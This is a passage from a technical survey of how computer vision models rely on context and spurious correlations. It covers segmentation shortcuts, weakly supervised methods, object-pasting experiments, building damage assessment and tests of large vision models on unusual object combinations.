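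Both tests have confounds. A network trained on biased data might treat the uniform fill as water or land, which would cause flips even if it had learned to recognise the birds well. When the fill covers the animal, its silhouette remains visible. The networks still located the blanked-out birds with an IoU of at least about 0.80. Achara and colleagues attribute this to the background, but a flat patch with a sharp edge would be easy to find anyway. On the cat and dog photographs, the networks sometimes labelled the patch as background, which makes a flip impossible, so that half of the test provides little evidence about cats and dogs.

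The researchers also averaged each network's internal features over the animal's pixels and trained a simple classifier to predict the setting from them. After biased training, a few components of these features were enough to predict it. The features at an animal's pixels therefore contain information about its surroundings, which restricting the output to those pixels would not remove.

### Flips that remain, and a score for finding them

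Two of the four training methods were meant to weaken the link with the setting. Group reweighting gives more weight to whichever of the four combinations has the highest loss. Background mixing pastes parts of other images into the background without changing the animal. With ResNet-50 on birds, each method reduced flips only slightly, from 12.6 to 11.7 percent. With the transformer, reweighting increased flips from 10.0 to 11.5 percent and mixing left them at 10.0. On cats and dogs, both methods increased the transformer's flips.

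Since many flips remained, Achara and colleagues proposed a *flip-risk score* to find them without knowing the right labels. For each pixel that the model labels as an animal, the score takes the two animal probabilities, rescales them to add up to one, and computes their entropy:

r = −p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂

The image's score is the average of r over those pixels. If a pixel has probabilities of 0.48 for cat, 0.32 for dog and 0.20 for background, the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.4, and r is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. If the rescaled values are 0.95 and 0.05, r is 0.20.

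When the researchers sorted the test images into ten equal groups by this score, flips were close to zero in the lowest groups and rose sharply in the highest. A person could review the highest-scoring tenth and catch a large share of the flips. But after biased training, flips also appeared in groups with lower scores, so the score was less selective for the models for which review mattered more.

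Entropy measures doubt, and a model can be confidently wrong. If it has learned that indoor animals are cats and gives an indoor dog a rescaled probability of 0.99 for cat, r is only 0.06. The score also leaves out animals that the model misses completely. A high score doesn't show that the setting caused the doubt, since a blurred animal in its usual surroundings can also produce one.

### When the labels do not say where the object is

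In *weakly supervised segmentation*, researchers train models on labels that list only the classes present in each photograph, because drawing masks is expensive. Jo, Yu and Kim (2023) say in *MARS* that this cuts labelling costs by a factor of more than 20. Without pixel labels to mark the outlines, however, a model may not learn where one object ends and the object that usually appears with it begins.

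Most of these methods start with a *class activation map*. A classifier computes features fₖ(p) at each location p, averages them over the N locations in the image, and adds up the averages with learned weights wₖ to get the score for a class. The order of the sums can be reversed:

score = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₚ fₖ(p) = (1/N) Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The score is therefore the average of a map M, which records how much each location contributed. The usual procedure keeps the locations with high values, refines their edges, and trains a segmentation network on the result as if it were a human-drawn mask. Newer methods often use CLIP instead of an ordinary classifier. *DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the similarity between CLIP's features for each image patch and its representation of the class name.

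Training constrains only the average of M. If the locations on a train contribute 6 to the total and the rails contribute 4, the score and the loss are the same as if the train contributed all 10. If every photograph with a train also shows rails and no other photograph does, "train" could refer to the vehicle, the rails or both, and each meaning fits every label. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of it won't show which one is right.

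Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, showed that a method can confuse an object with its background even when the two do not always appear together. They assume that the method knows the exact probability of the class given each small patch and marks every patch whose probability is above some threshold. This recovers the object only if each of its parts predicts the class at least as well as each part of the background. In an invented example of a duck on a pond, webbed feet indicate a duck with a probability of 0.5, because geese and swans also have them, while pond water indicates one with a probability of 0.7. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

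For the same reason, Choe and colleagues recommend adding pictures of ducks with visible feet and pictures of water without ducks to the training data. For trains, the equivalent would be pictures of empty tracks labelled as having no train.

Very little extra labelling can supply the missing information. In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) grouped the regions that a classifier had highlighted for each class by the similarity of their internal features. They asked a person to mark each group as the object or a distractor, which took a few clicks per class and under six hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In 182 classes, at least one group was a distractor. Discarding these groups improved localisation for those classes by 4.9 percent on average, and the share of speedboats located correctly rose from 42 to 80 percent.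 The network's features evidently already distinguished a speedboat from water, but the labels did not link the class name to the boat alone.

### Methods that try to separate trains from rails

A method that uses only image-level labels has to get this information from somewhere else, often from an assumption. Jo and colleagues assume that an object's usual companion also appears in the background of other images. Their method works as follows:

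1. A network trained without any labels computes features for each pixel.
2. Within each region that an existing method has labelled as train, a clustering algorithm splits the pixels into two groups.
3. The method compares each group with background regions from all the training images. The group that resembles them less is probably the train, and the other is probably rails.
4. It averages the most distinctive train groups and removes pixels that don't resemble this average.
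5. During training, the segmentation network's own predictions fill in the removed pixels, because the previous step also deletes useful details such as wheels and animals' eyes.

Jo and colleagues found companions that caused such errors in 35 percent of the 20 object classes in the PASCAL VOC benchmark. Their method raised mIoU there from 74.4 to 77.7 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for the same kind of network trained on pixel labels. The IoU gains were largest for trains (29 percent) and boats (9 percent), as we would expect if the method removed rails and water. On COCO, the method reached 49.4 percent mIoU, far below the 61.8 percent with pixel labels. The assumption would fail for a companion that the first method always labels as part of the object, because the background would then contain no examples of it.

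In *Separate and Conquer* (2024), Yang, Fu and colleagues cut each image into small patches, so that some show a train without rails or rails without a train. They label the patches using class activation maps, discard the doubtful ones, and train the network to give patches with the same label similar features and patches with different labels dissimilar ones. To measure false detections, they divide the number of pixels wrongly assigned to a class by the number correctly assigned to it. This *confusion ratio* includes every false detection, whereas an earlier version in *Railroad is not a Train* (2021) counts only pixels of the co-occurring class, such as rails labelled as train.

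| Class (usual companion) | IoU, earlier method | Confusion ratio, earlier method | IoU, new method | Confusion ratio, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat (water) | 43.6 | 1.11 | 68.4 | 0.32 |
| Train (rails) | 58.0 | 0.75 | 62.2 | 0.54 |
| Horse (person) | 83.4 | 0.09 | 85.9 | 0.05 |
| All classes | 71.1 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.23 |

The earlier method, ToCo (2023), has a slightly higher IoU for trains than a confusion ratio of 0.75 allows, so the ratios may be approximate. Even so, false detections remain the main difficulty with trains. At the new method's ratio of 0.54, IoU could be at most 1/1.54, or 65 percent, even if the model missed no train pixels, and the method reaches 62.2 percent. A network with the same backbone trained on pixel labels reaches an mIoU of 82.3 percent.

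Industrial smoke is a harder case because it nearly always appears near a chimney. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, Zhang and Hsu (2025) trained classifiers on 2,488 images labelled only as smoke or no smoke. The classifiers were accurate, but their maps often highlighted the surroundings. The IoU for smoke was 26.1 percent for a ResNet-50 and 13.2 percent for a small vision transformer. Zhang and Hsu attribute the transformer's lower score partly to self-attention spreading information across the image. They then trained a transformer to match the convolutional network's features as well as the labels, which raised the IoU to 47.4 percent. Refining the edges raised it to 52.9 percent, while a transformer trained on pixel labels reached 68.3 percent.

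Some of this gain may come from better handling of smoke's vague edges and its resemblance to cloud, rather than from separating smoke from chimneys. The 47.4 percent is also the best result from six values of a training setting, and the others ranged from 38.6 to 46.6 percent. If researchers use pixel masks to choose such a setting, some pixel-level information enters a method that is supposed to work without it. Choe and colleagues criticised this practice in localisation research. They found that recent methods no longer clearly beat plain class activation maps when all were tuned with the same number of fully labelled images. Training directly on those few images worked better still.

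Large pretrained models add outside information, but that information can contain the same association. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes how railway tracks push CLIP towards predicting a train, and attributes this to how often the two appear together in CLIP's training data. A method that uses CLIP to separate trains from rails could therefore make the same mistake.

### Shortcuts that survive pixel labels

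Pixel labels solve the identification problem because the model is penalised for labelling rails as train, but any cue that predicts the mask can still become a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports two examples in models trained on full masks. These shortcuts changed the outline of the predicted mask, whereas those in the bird experiment mostly changed the predicted class.

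The first example involves 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy. Clinicians often add text and small measuring marks, called calipers, to such images. Lin and colleagues trained a network on these images and tested it before and after removing the text and calipers by inpainting. They measured accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. Removing the marks lowered it from 77.0 to 70.9 percent for the fetal head and from 76.3 to 71.8 percent for the cervix, with smaller drops for the abdomen and femur.

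Traces of inpainting might explain some of this, but a second test avoids them. The researchers took 110 recordings in which a clinician froze the image and then added the marks, and compared the network's output before and after. The anatomy was identical, but the two outputs for the head had a Dice coefficient of 89.1 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for a network trained on images without marks. This measures stability rather than accuracy, and some of the change could come from the marks covering a few pixels. But the same marks changed the second network's output much less, so most of the first network's instability probably came from its training. Calipers are a useful cue on a saved image because a clinician has placed them on the structure, but they are not yet there during a live scan, when the network is supposed to help find it.

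The other example uses photographs of skin lesions, with no added marks. The lesion is usually near the centre, and convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros so that the output keeps its size. Near the border, these zeros enter a unit's receptive field, indicating that the edge is close. Pixels near the border are almost always healthy skin in the training data, so the network can learn to label them as background whatever they show.

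To test this, Lin and colleagues cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, which often put the lesion at the edge. A network trained on the original photographs became less accurate towards the border and labelled almost nothing there as lesion. A network trained on the random crops was about as accurate at the border as in the centre. Random cropping during training is a simple remedy for this shortcut, but according to a review they cite, fewer than 15 percent of papers on skin-lesion segmentation since 2014 had used it.

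## Experiments that keep the object and change its surroundings

Cropping a photograph so that a skin lesion lies at the edge moves the lesion within the frame without altering it. Researchers can go further and move an object into a different scene. If a model then labels the object differently, the cause is either the new surroundings or, as with erased objects, flaws in the editing.

### Pasting objects into photographs

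In an early demonstration, *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it at various positions in a photograph of a living room, and ran an object detector. At several positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the results for other objects, including some it did not overlap. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

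To see how common this was, they repeated the test on 29 images, moving the pasted object five pixels at a time and comparing the boxes around the original objects before and after. Using a fairly loose standard for whether the boxes agreed, they found that the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6 percent of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered other objects. At positions where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5 percent.

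In another test, the detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked out everything outside the box around the cat, but changed to cat when they also blanked out the other pixels inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to dog. The cat's own pixels were enough for the correct label, but other pixels could change it. Because random noise doesn't depict a scene, the last result shows sensitivity to surroundings in general rather than a learned association.

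Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that pasting leaves abrupt edges unlike those in ordinary photographs. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap too much, so losing one box can allow another to remain and cause further changes. Semantic segmentation models usually have no such step, so the results on distant objects are hard to apply to them.

Changing the background still affects detectors, though they have improved a great deal since 2018. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) replaced everything around the object in single-object COCO photographs with a scene that contained no other detectable objects. Across five detectors, the number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, while false detections fell. These are relative increases, probably from a small base. For example, a detector that went from missing 5 objects in 100 to missing 13 would show a rise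 of 160 percent. Moving an object within its own photograph had much less effect, and the detectors kept about 94 percent of their average precision.

We can check whether pasting itself caused the misses by comparing backgrounds that suit the object with backgrounds that do not. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked each pairing of object and scene by NPMI and counted how often a detector proposed any well-placed box for the object. That share fell by 22.5 percent in the least compatible fifth of cases, but by only 3.6 percent in the middle fifth. If pasting caused most of the misses, the drops should have been about equal across groups, although the groups also contain different objects. Surprisingly, the share fell by 9.9 percent in the most compatible fifth. They suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, scale and arrangement for familiar settings, and that a pasted object can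 fall outside it.

The same pattern appeared in unedited COCO photographs, but more weakly. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8 to 23 percent more in the most compatible fifth. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) studied networks that retrieve images of a given object. Softening the cut edges changed the results by 1.2 percentage points and left the ranking of ten networks unchanged, so the edges seem to matter little. Pasting the object into a random real scene lowered accuracy for all ten.

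In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects only within their own images. The largest moves lowered mIoU, averaged over 13 models, from 72.8 to 69.5 percent on images from PASCAL VOC and from 23.6 to 21.6 percent on images from COCO-Stuff. This suggests that the models depend only slightly on an object's exact position, but a moved object stays in the same scene, with most of the same objects. The test may also be too lenient, because Yin and colleagues excluded pixels on which a reference segmentation model had an unusually high or low loss. They did this to remove editing faults, but some of the high losses may have been genuine failures.

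### Damaged buildings among intact ones

The strongest evidence comes from satellite images of disasters. The standard dataset, xBD, pairs images from before and after 19 disasters and labels each building "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage" or "destroyed". Many models for this task are segmentation networks that assign a damage level to every pixel. Because a storm or an earthquake usually damages whole areas, damage to neighbouring buildings is good evidence that a building is damaged too.

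In *xFBD*, Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) suspected that the top five entries in a competition on xBD relied too much on context. They took images of Palu, Indonesia, from before the 2018 earthquake and tsunami, and blended one damaged building from a later image into each. For destroyed buildings, the fourth-placed entry had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82 on ordinary images and 0.07 on these composites. The other four entries did about as badly on the composites.

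Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, first on real buildings. They supplied each building's outline so the test measured only the damage label. For models that label pixels, they averaged the class probabilities inside the outline. They then grouped the 53,850 test buildings by how well each matched its neighbours, the other buildings within 64 pixels (about 30 metres).

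| Group | Definition | Buildings | Result across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same level | 43,056 | 94–96% given the right level |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 | 50–68% detected as damaged |
| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 | 57–78% labelled intact |
| Level-discordant | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 | 38–47% given the right level |

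The rest had mixed neighbours or none. Guo and colleagues call the isolated and level-discordant buildings *discordant*. These make up 3.6 percent of the total, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose no more than 3.6 points of overall accuracy. The competition's winning entry had the highest overall score of the nine models but ranked fifth on isolated buildings, averaged over damaged and intact ones.

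That average matters because a model can detect more isolated damaged buildings just by labelling more buildings as damaged. The three models that detected the most isolated damage also mislabelled the most isolated intact buildings. All nine models scored between 61 and 67 percent on the average of the two rates, while labelling every building as damaged would score 50 percent.

These results don't establish the cause, because isolated damage could be harder to see. A single damaged building in an intact street may have a small hole in its roof, while a building in a flattened district is usually rubble.

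### Moving buildings without changing their pixels

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues moved ordinary, concordant buildings into new neighbourhoods:

1. Choose 500 damaged and 500 intact buildings that agree with their neighbours.
2. Cut out each building with a rim of four pixels, from both the "before" and the "after" image.
3. Paste both cut-outs onto a vacant site in another pair of images. The site has at least four buildings nearby, all of them intact or all of them heavily damaged.
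4. Run the model and count the building as damaged if the combined probability of the three damage levels is above 0.5.

The results cover seven of the nine models, leaving out the two that also take building outlines as input, and exclude floods. When the researchers moved damaged buildings among intact ones, the models recognised the damage in only 11 to 23 percent of cases. When they moved intact buildings among heavily damaged ones, the models classified the moved buildings as damaged in 73 to 87 percent of cases. After the researchers removed the pasted buildings by inpainting, the models still assigned a damage level to 56 to 89 percent of the sites.

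The seam around each pasted building cannot easily explain both results. If the models mistook the seam for damage, they would have labelled more of the relocated damaged buildings as damaged. If the seam hid damage, they would have labelled fewer of the relocated intact buildings that way. Instead, the labels for both groups shifted towards the condition of the surrounding buildings. Moving buildings between two intact streets would give a more direct estimate of the effect of pasting.

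Even so, the percentages probably overstate how often the models fail on real buildings. The models detected 50 to 68 percent of real isolated damage, far more than after the moves. A real damaged building often has debris in its yard, most of which lies outside the four-pixel rim moved with the building, and up to a quarter of its neighbours may be damaged too. The real group also includes floods. The moves show that the neighbourhood can change the label, but the groups of real buildings give a better idea of how many errors to expect.

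### Separating the shortcut from rarity

Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier on *tight crops*, which show only the building and the same four-pixel rim, enlarged to fill the input. After the move, it still recognised 90 to 91 percent of the damaged buildings and called only 4 to 5 percent of the intact ones damaged. This stability is partly guaranteed because the crop hides both the new neighbours and the seam. But it confirms that the pasted pixels usually contained enough evidence for the right label, so missing evidence does not explain the other models' errors.

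The same classifier also missed 38 to 46 percent of real isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for concordant ones. Its input excluded the neighbouring buildings, so they can't have caused these misses. Guo and colleagues attribute them to isolated damage being rare in training and looking different. Some labels may also be doubtful, because Melamed and colleagues found buildings with different damage levels but no visible difference between their roofs.

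A classifier of the same design that saw the surroundings labelled 75 percent of isolated intact buildings as intact, and hiding the surroundings raised this to 84 percent. Detection of isolated damage did not improve, going from 58 to 57 percent. Neighbours therefore seem to cause many of the false alarms, while rarity and appearance may account for more of the missed damage. However, the tight crop also removes debris that helps identify damage, which could have cancelled out a gain.

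Some errors after the moves would be reasonable even for a model that combined the evidence correctly. The tight-crop classifier called about 90 percent of relocated damaged buildings damaged and about 4.5 percent of intact ones, so a "damaged" prediction is about 20 times as likely for a damaged building as for an intact one. The group sizes suggest that mostly intact streets in xBD have roughly 50 intact buildings for each damaged one. Together these give odds of 2.5 to 1 that the building is intact, so a model with only this prediction and the right prior would miss the damage too.

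But 20 to 1 is an average over clear and unclear cases, and a collapsed roof should favour damage by much more. The evidence of over-reliance would be stronger if a model that gave more weight to the building made fewer errors on discordant buildings without making more on the rest.

### When the surroundings are part of the label

Floods are an exception because of how xBD defines damage. Under its scale, a building with water around it has minor damage, one surrounded by water or mud has major damage, and one covered by either is destroyed. Annotators and models both need information about a building's surroundings to apply these definitions. Hiding the surroundings lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, by 0.09 on floods but by 0.01 on other disasters.

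Under the definition, a flooded house with an undamaged roof and a dry house with the same roof should get different labels. If a researcher pasted the dry house into the flood and the model labelled it damaged, the model would be right, and scoring the change as an error would penalise a correct answer. Guo and colleagues therefore left floods out of the moving test.

The scale is similar for volcanoes. Volcanic flow near a building counts as minor damage, and encroaching flow counts as major damage. Guo and colleagues make an exception only for floods, so a few apparent errors in their other results may also be correct uses of context.

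### Combining three models

Their remedy adds two small classifiers, called experts, to the unchanged existing model. One is the tight-crop classifier. The other also takes the surroundings as input, but in half of its training examples a program replaces everything beyond a narrow rim around the building with the surroundings of another building from the same disaster, blends the edges, and keeps the original label. Discordant buildings are also sampled five times as often as the others during its training.

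The method multiplies the three models' probabilities and chooses the damage level c with the highest product, which is the same as the highest sum of logarithms:

ĉ = argmax_c Σₖ log pₖ(c | x)

Here pₖ(c | x) is the probability that model k gives to level c for building x. With only two levels, the existing model might give a building in an intact street a probability of 0.95 for intact and 0.05 for damaged, while the tight-crop expert gives 0.10 and 0.90 and the other expert gives 0.30 and 0.70. Multiplying the three probabilities for each level gives 0.0285 for intact and 0.0315 for damaged, so the label changes to damaged. If the tight-crop expert had given 0.20 and 0.80, the label would have stayed intact. Context still affects the label, but it no longer determines the label when the building itself is clear.

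| Measure | Existing models | With the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Intact buildings called damaged after a move | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Damaged buildings still recognised after a move | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Real isolated intact buildings labelled intact | 57–78% | 68–80% |
| Real isolated damaged buildings detected | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Concordant buildings given the right level | 94–96% | 95–96% |

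The moving test probably overstates the method's benefit, because one expert has no access to the new surroundings and the other was trained on similar composites. On real isolated buildings, counting intact and damaged ones together, errors fell by less, 8 to 18 percent, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Detection of isolated damage rose for five models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. But accuracy on concordant buildings hardly changed, so the existing models had been giving the building itself too little weight.

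Combining any three models tends to help, so Guo and colleagues ran a control with three ordinary classifiers that all saw the surroundings. Macro-F1 rose from 0.785 for one classifier to 0.799 for three, slightly more than the 0.796 for one classifier with the two experts. Average accuracy on isolated buildings rose only from 66.9 to 67.4 percent in the control, but reached 70.1 percent with the experts. The experts' design therefore explains the improvement on isolated buildings but not the improvement in macro-F1.

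The method takes under an hour per expert to train on one graphics processor, but it requires two extra networks at every use and an accurate outline of each building. The researchers switched it off for floods, where it had lowered macro-F1 by up to 0.04 for five of the nine models, so someone has to specify the type of disaster. It also did little to improve detection of isolated damage in radar images, which stayed between 7 and 11 percent.

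None of the models had trained on data from the 2023 earthquake in the Turkish town of İslahiye, where isolated damage was more common than in xBD. Three models found between 1 and 32 percent of the destroyed buildings there without the method, and between 32 and 42 percent with it. The method also removed 9 of one model's 11 false alarms on the outskirts, where fresh snow had changed the ground around intact houses.

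### Retraining on pasted examples

Melamed and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy, which was to train the model further on composites with a single damaged building. Guo and colleagues tried this on a classifier that saw the surroundings. It then detected 88 percent of the damaged buildings in new composites, but the results on real buildings were disappointing:

| Version | Isolated damaged detected | Isolated intact labelled intact | Macro-F1 |
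|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.4% | 75.4% | 0.785 |
| Retrained on composites | 60.7% | 72.6% | 0.773 |
| Original with the two experts | 60.7% | 79.5% | 0.796 |

The retrained classifier found slightly more isolated damage but also raised more false alarms, which would also happen if it had simply become more likely to label any building as damaged. Its success on the composites must have come largely from learning what composites look like. Shetty and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect, in which the training that did best on their edited images did less well on real photographs of unusual scenes.

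The original experiment had a more encouraging result. Melamed and colleagues tested their retrained network on 45 real damaged buildings in undamaged surroundings and 45 undamaged buildings. After retraining, the F1 score rose from zero to 0.51 for major damage and from zero to 0.19 for destroyed buildings. The two studies used different networks, and Melamed and colleagues' had more room to improve because it initially found no isolated damage. Their test was small and apparently included no intact buildings in damaged surroundings, so it could not have detected the extra false alarms that Guo and colleagues found. The undamaged buildings came from the composites and the damaged ones from real images, which may have given the network another way to tell them apart.

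### New backgrounds for models that take a text prompt

Like the models in the bus and taxi test, promptable segmentation models outline whatever fits a name the user types, or nothing if nothing fits. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such models, including Meta's SAM 3, on CAFE, a set of 2,146 edited photographs. Each edit keeps the object's outline but repaints its surface (a suitcase with giraffe markings), replaces its surroundings (a teddy bear in snow) or changes its material (an aeroplane made of cloud).

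Each photograph comes with a correct name and a misleading one, such as "teddy bear" and "polar bear". The table gives the percentage of misleading names that each model accepted. The first column of figures covers the 593 photographs with new surroundings.

| Model | New surroundings | New surface | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | 4.7 | 1.1 | 63.3 |
| SAM 3 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 66.3 |
| SAM 3 checked by GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 29.2 |
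| OWLv2 with SAM | 25.5 | 7.0 | 62.7 |
| YOLO-World | 70.5 | 18.7 | 89.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |

New surroundings seldom misled SAM 3, and its overall rate of 21.2 percent comes mostly from changes of material. In the third row, the language model GPT-5.5 can try other names, zoom in on the outlines and reject them. This more than halved the errors when the material was changed but increased them when the surroundings were changed.

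The high rates are harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted the same misleading names before the edits. Grounded SAM 2 accepted nearly every name in all three groups, so its 98.1 percent is weak evidence about context. YOLO-World accepted many more wrong names when the surroundings changed than when the surface changed, which looks more like an effect of context. But the names differ between the groups, and a model that applies "polar bear" loosely might also accept it for a teddy bear on a sofa.

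A promptable model can accept both "teddy bear" and "polar bear" for the same object in separate requests, whereas in semantic segmentation a wrong class always replaces the right one. The models accepted the misleading name and rejected or misplaced the correct one for the same object in only 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the photographs with new surroundings.

The scenes are also deliberately extreme. The editing rules required a setting strongly incompatible with the object, and their examples include a boat among desert dunes and a dog under water. Annotators kept only 4.4 percent of the 48,423 edits, which removed obvious faults, but the remaining scenes are still unlikely to occur. The results can therefore show that a model segments an object when prompted with the wrong name in a strange scene, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. In one edited photograph that is closer to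 everyday life, a desktop computer sits in a clinic, and SAM 3 outlined its screen when prompted for an ECG monitor.

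## Tests of newer and larger models on unusual combinations

SAM 3 and GPT-5.5 are recent, but most of the networks in the removal and relocation experiments were older and smaller. Newer models train on as many as two billion images. With that many examples, a model could reasonably be expected to recognize a cat outdoors without relying on a sofa. Gairola and colleagues tested this expectation on detectors, classifiers and vision-language models.

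### Photographs with usual and unusual company

The researchers started from the 5,000 validation photographs in COCO. For each of the 80 classes, they ranked the other classes by NPMI and called the top fifth its usual companions and the bottom fifth its unusual companions. A photograph of a dog is a usual case if it shows at least one of the dog's usual companions and none of its unusual ones. It is an unusual case if it shows at least one unusual companion and no usual ones. There were 3,501 usual cases and 389 unusual ones, so the researchers cut the usual cases to 465, keeping about as many for each class as there were unusual cases.

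The gap is a model's score on the usual cases minus its score on the unusual ones:

| Model | Task | Measure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, Swin-L | Detection | Average precision | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detection of named objects | Average precision | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | Classification | F1 | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | Detection | Average precision | 9.5 |
| CLIP | Classification | Average precision | 9.5 |
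| OpenCLIP | Classification | Average precision | 11.0 |

DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2. In a linear probe, researchers leave such a network unchanged and train only a single final layer on top of it. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP trained on more data. The tasks and measures differ, so only rows of the same kind can be compared. The two Co-DINO detectors are of the same kind, and the gap for the larger transformer was little more than half that for the older convolutional network.

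The size of these gaps is uncertain. If unusual companions caused all of the difference, a sharper contrast between the two groups should widen it. But for a retrained Co-DINO with ResNet-50, the gap was 4.9 points with the top and bottom tenths, 9.2 with the top and bottom fifths, 3.9 with the top and bottom 30 percent, and 9.2 when the researchers split the companions into halves. Small samples probably explain much of this variation, since 28 of the 64 classes in the main comparison have fewer than three unusual photographs.

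Objects365, another photograph collection, allows a larger test, with about 4,000 images in each group. The same detector had a gap of 2.4 points when COCO's counts determined which combinations were usual, and 4.6 points when Objects365's own counts did. For a DINOv3 classifier with all its layers retrained, the gaps were 13.8 and 7.9 points. The gap appears in every version of the test, but its size varies too much between versions to summarize in one number. Some of it may come from the photographs themselves, because objects in unusual combinations could be smaller or harder to see.

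### Rendered scenes and a check with people

Natural photographs can't cover the most unusual combinations, since nearly half of all pairs of COCO classes never appear together in a validation image. Gairola and colleagues therefore built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 computer-generated scenes. Each scene has one main object and up to five others, chosen so that either every pair of objects is usual or every pair is unusual. A further group uses pairs that, with some exceptions, never appear together in COCO's training photographs. About 64 percent of these pairs do appear together in Objects365, so they are less unusual than the COCO photographs suggest.

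A language model writes a caption that places each object in a scene, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 renders the scene. SAM 3 then finds and outlines the objects. Other models check for unrequested objects, since a stray plate could help a classifier recognise a fork. Fewer than half of the rendered scenes passed all the checks.

The table shows how scores changed as the researchers added objects. DINOv3 is the fully retrained classifier, scored by F1, and Co-DINO is the ResNet-50 detector, scored by average precision. In the first row, the main object appears alone, so only the background can be usual or unusual.

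| Other objects | DINOv3, usual | DINOv3, unusual | Co-DINO, usual | Co-DINO, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 90.5 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

Four unusual companion objects cut the classifier's score almost in half, while an unusual background did not lower it. Four usual companions lowered it by less than 3 points, so the number of objects is not the main cause of the drop. The detector's score fell much less. Grounding DINO, which was trained on several datasets, had a still smaller drop, with a gap of 3.7 points at four companions.

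Poor rendering could produce the same pattern if the generator draws a toaster badly whenever the scene also includes a giraffe. To check this, the researchers showed people 100 scenes with a lone object and 100 from the never-seen group, and asked them to list everything they could identify. People named the main object in 98.3 percent of the first set and 97.3 percent of the second. The retrained DINOv3 classifier fell from 98 to 67 percent on the same scenes.

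The people saw an earlier version of the benchmark with looser quality checks, which should have made rendering faults more likely to show up. The classifier also worked on small images, 224 pixels on a side, so fine detail might have been missing. But when another copy of the network was trained with extra objects pasted into its images, its score fell only from 100 to 96 percent. The input therefore contained enough evidence to recognise nearly all the objects, but the ordinary classifier failed to use it when objects appeared in unusual combinations, which comes close to over-reliance on context.

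### More data and larger models

The models in the survey differ in both training data and size. In an appendix, Gairola and colleagues try to separate the effects of the two, using the average gap over scenes with zero to four companions.

Training on more data did not narrow the gap. It was 10.8 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and 14.7 points for an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained on two billion. Across three generations of DINO, the gap rose from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9 points as the training set grew from about 1.3 million images to 1.7 billion. The DINO generations also differ in training method, so the comparison between CLIP and OpenCLIP better isolates the effect of data.

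Larger models did somewhat better. The gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 for the largest, although nearly all of the improvement came before the largest size. The smallest model also divides images into coarser patches, which may account for part of its larger gap. For DINOv3, the gap fell from 28.1 to 19.8 points, while the score on never-seen pairs rose from 19.0 to 52.8. A larger model can thus recognise far more objects in unusual combinations and still do much worse on them than on familiar scenes.

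These results fit the prediction that more data of the same kind will not cure the problem. Two billion web photographs are more varied than COCO, but photographers everywhere take pictures of boats on water. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* explains how CLIP's training turns this regularity into a bias. CLIP learns by making each image's representation similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. The paper splits an image's representation into parts:

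f(image) = e(object) + e(scene) + r(object, scene) + remainder

Here e(object) and e(scene) are the average contributions of the object and the scene, and r is an extra contribution from the particular combination. CLIP scores a class by how similar the whole representation is to that of the class name, so the score splits into the same parts. Because water helps to match a photograph of a boat to a caption about a boat, training makes e(water) more similar to "boat", and the effect is stronger the more often the two occur together. A picture of empty water can therefore score highly for "boat".

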